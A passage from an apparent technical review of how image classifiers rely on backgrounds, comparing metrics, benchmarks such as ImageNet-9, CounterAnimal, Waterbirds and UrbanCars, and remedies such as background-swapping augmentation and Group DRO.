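RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average, so RFS ranges from −1 to 1. A model that scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object has an RFS of 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33. One that scores 95% and 85% has an RFS of 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50, so it counts as more focused on the object even though its difference in percentage points is smaller. Like log-odds, RFS corrects for the limited room for differences near 100% accuracy, but it makes different assumptions.

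Every model had a new last layer for the ten classes and scored above 90% on clean images. Their ordinary accuracy hardly differed, but their sensitivity to the background, as measured by RFS, differed considerably. Adversarially trained ResNets had lower RFS than ordinary ones, which agrees with their larger background gaps on ImageNet-9. Contrastive training also lowered RFS, in both ResNets and transformers. This training teaches a network to match related images, such as the altered copies of the same photograph used by SimCLR, or to match images with their captions, as in CLIP.

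Moayeri and colleagues also found that larger models tolerated noise better overall, and that transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise grew stronger. Across models, sensitivity to the object was low for birds and ships, and noise on the background often reduced accuracy on these classes more than noise on the object. Noise is a limited substitute for a new setting, because a lizard on a noisy rock is still on a rock. The test measures how much damage to the background disturbs a model, not how much a misleading background biases it towards a wrong answer.

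### Architecture and training data

One design choice makes a difference on both scales. The number at the end of a vision transformer's name, such as ViT-B/32, is the width of its image patches in pixels. On CounterAnimal, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 loses 15.5 points and ViT-B/16 loses 10.0, or 0.79 and 0.63 in log-odds. Smaller patches also help CLIP with every training collection for which Wang and colleagues tested both sizes:

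| CLIP training collection | ViT-B/32, loss in log-odds | ViT-B/16, loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| LAION-2B | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Smaller patches give the network more detail about the animal, so it needs the background less. The CLIP comparison somewhat favours smaller patches because the photographs were selected using a ViT-B/32, but that cannot explain the difference between the ImageNet models. More detail would also help a model find a camouflaged animal, so part of the benefit may not come from relying less on the background.

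The effect of training data is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that a larger collection did not necessarily reduce CLIP's losses, but a strictly filtered one did. For ViT-B/16, moving from LAION-2B to the filtered DFN-2B cuts the loss from 20.0 points to 14.4, but the loss in log-odds barely changes, from 0.88 to 0.86. Filtering made that model better at recognising animals in both settings, with little sign that it changed how much the model relied on the setting. With DataComp-1B, another filtered collection, the log-odds loss is slightly smaller, at 0.82.

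CLIP's training method gives no protection by itself, according to a theorem by Wang and colleagues. They consider two classes, an object signal with average strength 1 and a background signal with average strength μ, which agrees with the label in almost all the training images. If μ is large enough, and for large training sets, the error on images whose background contradicts the label is at least about

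1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μ) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μ − 1)²s²)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the spread of the object signal and s is the spread of the background signal. With σ = 1, s = 0.5 and μ = 2, κ is −0.4, so the model gets at least 65.5% of images wrong when the background conflicts with the label. When the background agrees with the label, it gets at least 97.7% right. The theorem assumes that the background signal is stronger than the object signal, so it shows that matching images with captions can teach a model to rely on the background, but not that real CLIP models do so more than others.

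Wang and colleagues tested CLIP's training method, which matches images to captions, on nine classes in which 80% of each class's training images had the same background colour. Fine-tuning CLIP with this method gave no real advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when the colours changed, even when the captions named the colour. The differences between CLIP and ImageNet models on CounterAnimal are therefore more likely to come from the training images, or from how Wang and colleagues chose the photographs, than from the training method.

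Architecture and training data don't clearly explain the differences between networks on ImageNet-9 either. In Paul and Chen's 2021 figures, converted to log-odds, the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy is 0.55 for a vision transformer with extra training data, 0.51 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.28 for BiT. The transformer and the ResNet-50 have nearly the same gap despite differing in both architecture and data. BiT has the same basic design as the ResNet-50 and, like the transformer, uses extra data, but its gap is about half as large as theirs. Later ImageNet-9 results can be added to this comparison only if they include both accuracies, so the single accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report can't be used.

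The class of object may matter as much as the choice of model. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images sorted by how strongly they show the misleading cues of their class, which can include the setting. The losses in accuracy for individual classes correlated at 0.69 on average between pairs of quite different models. A class that one network recognises mainly in its usual surroundings is therefore likely to be difficult for a more accurate network too. The paper also found that CLIP lost much of its advantage on such images when its last layer was replaced with one trained on ImageNet and the rest of the network was left unchanged.

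## What training on swapped backgrounds gains and costs

Training on ordinary photographs does not discourage a network from using the background, which usually helps it classify them. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand images, whose backgrounds carry no information about the label. It scored 71.5% on the Mixed-Rand test images, against 53.6% for a ResNet-50 trained on Original. On the Original test photographs, it scored much lower than the Original-trained network, at 73.2% against 86.0%.

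Its BG-Gap, the difference between accuracy on Mixed-Same and on Mixed-Rand, fell almost to zero. The table compares the model with four other ResNet-50s that Xiao and colleagues trained (accuracies in percent, gaps in percentage points).

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 23.0 |
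| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | −0.2 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | −4.8 |
| IN-9L | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 71.2 | 14.3 |

The accuracy of the network trained on Mixed-Rand hardly depends on the background. It falls by only 1.7 points when the test images change from Original to Mixed-Rand, while the accuracy of the network trained on Original falls by 32.4 points.

### Practice with pasted images

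The Mixed-Rand network was trained and tested on pasted images, so part of its 18-point gain might come from getting used to rough edges and tiled patches. The Mixed-Same network controls for this because its training images had the same kinds of artifacts, but their backgrounds still matched the label. It scored 51.4% on the Mixed-Rand test, slightly worse than the network trained without pasted images. The random backgrounds therefore explain nearly all of the gain, and familiarity with pasting explains little or none of it.

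On Original, the Mixed-Rand network scored 12.7 points lower than the network trained on Original. The control network, trained on Mixed-Same, scored 10.9 points lower, although it could still use the background as a clue. Most of the Mixed-Rand network's loss therefore probably comes from training on cut-outs, which can lack legs and tails, and only a little from ignoring the background. This is uncertain because the two networks may have lost accuracy for different reasons.

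Training on mismatched backgrounds doesn't by itself stop a network from relying on them. In Mixed-Next, insects always appear against backgrounds from one particular other class, and the network trained on it learned that pattern. It got 78.1% on Mixed-Next but only 52.3% on Original. On Only-BG-T, where the object is missing, it got 8.2%, below the 11.1% expected from guessing, presumably because it predicted the class usually paired with each background in training. Its BG-Gap is also negative, meaning that a matching background lowers its accuracy.

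The last row of the table weakens the case for Mixed-Rand training. The IN-9L network trained on about four times as many images, all ordinary photographs. Its BG-Gap is 14.3 points, yet it beats the Mixed-Rand network by four points on Mixed-Rand and 23 points on Original, and ties with it on Mixed-Next. A gap near zero means only that a network is about equally accurate on both kinds of background, and that accuracy may be low. A fair comparison would need a network trained on background-swapped versions of as many photographs as IN-9L has, which Xiao and colleagues do not report.

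The milder remedies (finer labels, more data and adversarial training) came nowhere near closing the gap. Only training on Mixed-Rand made the gap smaller than that of the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. Measuring the gap with Mixed-Next instead of Mixed-Rand led to the same conclusions.

The network seems to have learned more about shape from the extra photographs in IN-9L. The network trained on Original scored 9.3 points higher when a black silhouette replaced the object than when a black rectangle did, and the IN-9L network scored 21.8 points higher. Silhouettes also leave more of the background visible than rectangles do, but that is true for both networks.

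### Swapping backgrounds in self-supervised learning

Later work mixed swapped images with ordinary ones instead of replacing the whole training set. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos did this for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled photographs, in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*. As in SimCLR, the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one photograph, such as two crops. In MoCo-v2, one of the three methods they tested, the network must also tell the second copy apart from 65,536 copies of other photographs, called negatives.

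The background offers a shortcut here, because two crops of a lizard on a rock both contain rock. Ryali and colleagues tried three changes:

- They replaced the background with plain grey.
- They replaced it with a tiled background from another photograph.
- They did the latter to both copies, and also added a negative that shows a different picture's content on the first copy's background. They call this BG_Swaps.

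A simplified example shows why the added negative matters. Let the similarity of two images be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and let there be just one negative. The network's probability of picking the right partner is then

P = e^(s₊) / (e^(s₊) + e^(s₋))

where s₊ is its similarity to the true partner and s₋ its similarity to the negative. Suppose the first copy shows a lizard on a rock.

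| Partner | Negative | P if the network compares objects | P if it compares backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard on rock | Dog on lawn | 73% | 73% |
| Lizard on sand | Dog on lawn | 73% | 50% |
| Lizard on sand | Dog on rock | 73% | 27% |

In the first row, which is ordinary training, comparing backgrounds works as well as comparing lizards. In the second row, comparing backgrounds works no better than guessing. In the third, it leads to the wrong answer, so training pushes the network away from comparing backgrounds.

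Ryali and colleagues found the outlines with a detector trained without human labels. They altered only some of the images. In one set of MoCo-v2 experiments, each copy had a 10% chance of getting a new background, and a matched negative appeared 20% of the time. They then trained a final layer on ordinary photographs with ImageNet's labels. The table gives their ImageNet-9 results for the shorter of two training lengths, with the gaps also converted to log-odds.

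| Method | Backgrounds in training | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | Ordinary | 81.8% | 70.7% | 11.1 | 0.62 |
| MoCo-v2 | Some grey | 84.0% | 76.3% | 7.7 | 0.49 |
| MoCo-v2 | BG_Swaps | 87.9% | 84.1% | 3.8 | 0.32 |
| BYOL | Ordinary | 86.2% | 79.6% | 6.6 | 0.47 |
| BYOL | Some random | 90.1% | 85.5% | 4.6 | 0.43 |
| SwAV | Ordinary | 82.2% | 71.3% | 10.9 | 0.62 |
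| SwAV | Some random | 86.3% | 77.0% | 9.3 | 0.63 |

The gap in percentage points shrinks for all three methods. In log-odds, it halves for MoCo-v2 with BG_Swaps but stays about the same for BYOL and SwAV, which don't use negatives and so can't use a matched negative. Training on random backgrounds made BYOL and SwAV better at recognising objects in any setting, but there is little sign that it changed how much they rely on the background.

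Unlike Mixed-Rand training, this training did not lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Adding BG_Swaps raised MoCo-v2's accuracy on ImageNet from 67.7% to 69.5%. When only 1% of the labels were used to train the last layer, it raised the accuracy of a longer-trained version from 52.0% to 56.0%. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 14.4% to 18.2%, more than the 1.8-point gain on ImageNet, but remained very low. BG_Swaps halved the log-odds gap on ImageNet-9 but gained less than four points on ObjectNet, so something other than the rooms in the background, such as the rotation of the objects, probably causes most of this network's errors there.

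Altering backgrounds did not improve ordinary training with labels. Ryali and colleagues altered the backgrounds of between 10% and 50% of the images while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and its accuracy stayed between 75.9% and 76.6%, against 76.4% with unaltered images. Training for 300 passes through the data instead of 90 made little difference. They suggest that background changes help most when training compares images with each other. These accuracies were measured on ordinary photographs, and a network could rely less on backgrounds without becoming more accurate on such images. The loss of accuracy can also be small. Ryali and colleagues' network lost 0.4 points when half its training images had random backgrounds, whereas Xiao and colleagues' network, trained only on composites, lost almost 13.

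Training a network to ignore backgrounds makes it worse at tasks where the background is the answer, such as recognising a kitchen. Places-205 is a collection of photographs labelled by type of place. With a last layer fitted to it, MoCo-v2 reached 28.7% accuracy when trained without background changes and 25.8% when trained with BG_Swaps. BYOL fell from 44.5% to 42.1% with random backgrounds and to 40.0% with grey ones.

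### Automated Background Swapping

Random swapping needs to know where each object is. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tried to get by with a few hundred rough outlines. On Waterbirds, the set of bird cut-outs pasted over land or water, their method works as follows:

1. A person lays a 16-by-16 grid over 287 of the 4,795 training images and marks the squares that contain part of the bird. This took one annotator a little over four hours.
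2. A small network, the detector, learns from these grids and then marks the bird in every training image.
3. The method takes two masks from the detector. A strict one cuts out the bird with as little background as possible, and a generous one removes the bird from the background so that no feathers remain.
4. An inpainting network fills the hole in the background.
5. At each training step, the method picks a bird, picks one of the two classes at random, and takes a background from an image of that class. It rotates, resizes and shifts the bird before pasting it.

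The last step uses the class as a stand-in for background type, because nearly all the waterbirds in the training set are over water, so nobody has to label the backgrounds. About half of the waterbirds now appear on backgrounds from landbird images.

The usual measure on Waterbirds is accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background the classifier does worst on. The training set has 3,498 landbirds over land and 1,057 waterbirds over water, but only 184 landbirds over water and 56 waterbirds over land. Roder and Schweighofer trained once on the full set and once without the two rare combinations. They compared their method with Group DRO, which concentrates training on the combination with the largest error, and with a 2021 method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg that needs the exact outline of every training object.

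| Training method | Worst combination, all training images | Worst combination, rare ones left out | Overall, rare ones left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| Automated Background Swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Group DRO fails once the rare combinations of bird and background are removed from the training set, because it has no such images to give more weight to. Swapping backgrounds creates those images. Practice with pasted images does not explain swapping's advantage, because every image in Waterbirds is a composite and all the methods trained on them.

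The accuracy of the masks matters more than how the removed area is filled. Replacing the inpainting network with the average colour of the image lowered the worst-combination accuracy by only about two points. Masks that included extra background did little harm, but masks that missed parts of the bird did a lot, and *ForAug* found the same on ImageNet.

Results on whole generated images were more mixed. Spawrious is a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. On its easiest task, swapping backgrounds gave 88.9% accuracy on the worst combination of breed and setting, no better than the 89.1% from ordinary training. On the next task, swapping raised that accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5%. CLIP got 90.3% on the same task without any training on the set.

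I expect smaller gains outside such benchmarks. Waterbirds has two classes, and its makers built in the link between bird and background. Roder and Schweighofer also tuned every method, including their own, using validation accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, with the rare combinations available in training. Someone who had no pictures of landbirds over water could not tune a method this way. Roder and Schweighofer did not test their method on ImageNet-9, so its effect on the BG-Gap is unknown.

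### Removing one misleading cue can strengthen another

Roder and Schweighofer also tried general-purpose changes to the training images, such as CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another. When the Waterbirds training set had no rare combinations, adding these changes to ordinary training lowered the worst-combination accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that the changes strengthened the model's reliance on the background.

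Zhiheng Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) had already seen CutMix do this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite images that each show a car on a city or country background with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background matches the car type in 95% of images, and so, independently, does the second object. Both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%.

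An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 97.6% when the test images had the same mixture as the training images. Its accuracy dropped 15.3 points when only the background was wrong, 11.2 when only the second object was wrong, and 69.2 when both were. With CutMix, the drop for a wrong background grew to 45.0 points, while the drop for a wrong second object shrank to 4.8.

Methods designed to remove a misleading cue had the same problem when they knew about only one of the two:

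| Group DRO given labels for | Loss when the background is wrong | Loss when the second object is wrong | Loss when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The background | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| The second object | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Both | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the accuracy lost to the other cue, and correcting for the other cue did the same for the background. Both versions still did better than ordinary training when both cues were misleading. Training that used knowledge of both cues helped far more, but accuracy on the usual mixture of images fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

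Some methods try to discover the misleading cue instead. Just Train Twice trains one network briefly, then trains another with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. With one pass of brief training, it reduced the background loss to 8.1 points but raised the loss for the second object to 13.3. With two passes, it raised the background loss to 23.3 and reduced the loss for the second object to 5.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which an ordinary network learns the cues. After one pass, its answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the second object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, the figures were 71.2% and 71.8%.

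On ImageNet, the evidence for a trade-off is much weaker. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 with swapped backgrounds, and the BG-Gap fell from 5.19 to 4.67 points. The network also seemed to rely more on another cue they had discovered, a watermark in Chinese characters that appears on many training photographs of cartons. Stamping such a watermark on test images raised accuracy on the carton class by 30 points before the background training and by 36 points after it. But ImageNet has only 50 test photographs of cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three photographs. The change in the BG-Gap amounts to about 21 images out of 4,050. Training on images with altered textures, which was meant to reduce reliance on texture, widened the BG-Gap to 5.66, a similarly small change.

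Larger differences appeared between models trained on different data. A vision transformer trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, with only its last layer fitted to ImageNet, lost 19.8 points of accuracy on paintings and sculptures, while one trained on ImageNet alone lost 50.4. But the Instagram model's BG-Gap was larger, at 10.4 points against 5.4. Fitting the whole pretrained network to ImageNet reduced the gap to 4.4 points.

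Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and one for unaltered images. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a test image has, and that estimate sets the weight given to each layer. On UrbanCars, the three losses fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. On ImageNet, the BG-Gap fell to 3.82 points and the carton rise fell to 10, while ordinary accuracy dropped by 0.14 points. The BG-Gap may have shrunk partly because one of the layers had trained on images with swapped backgrounds, much like the ones in the test. The method also works only for cues that somebody has listed in advance, and researchers had used ImageNet for more than a decade before Li and colleagues reported the watermark.
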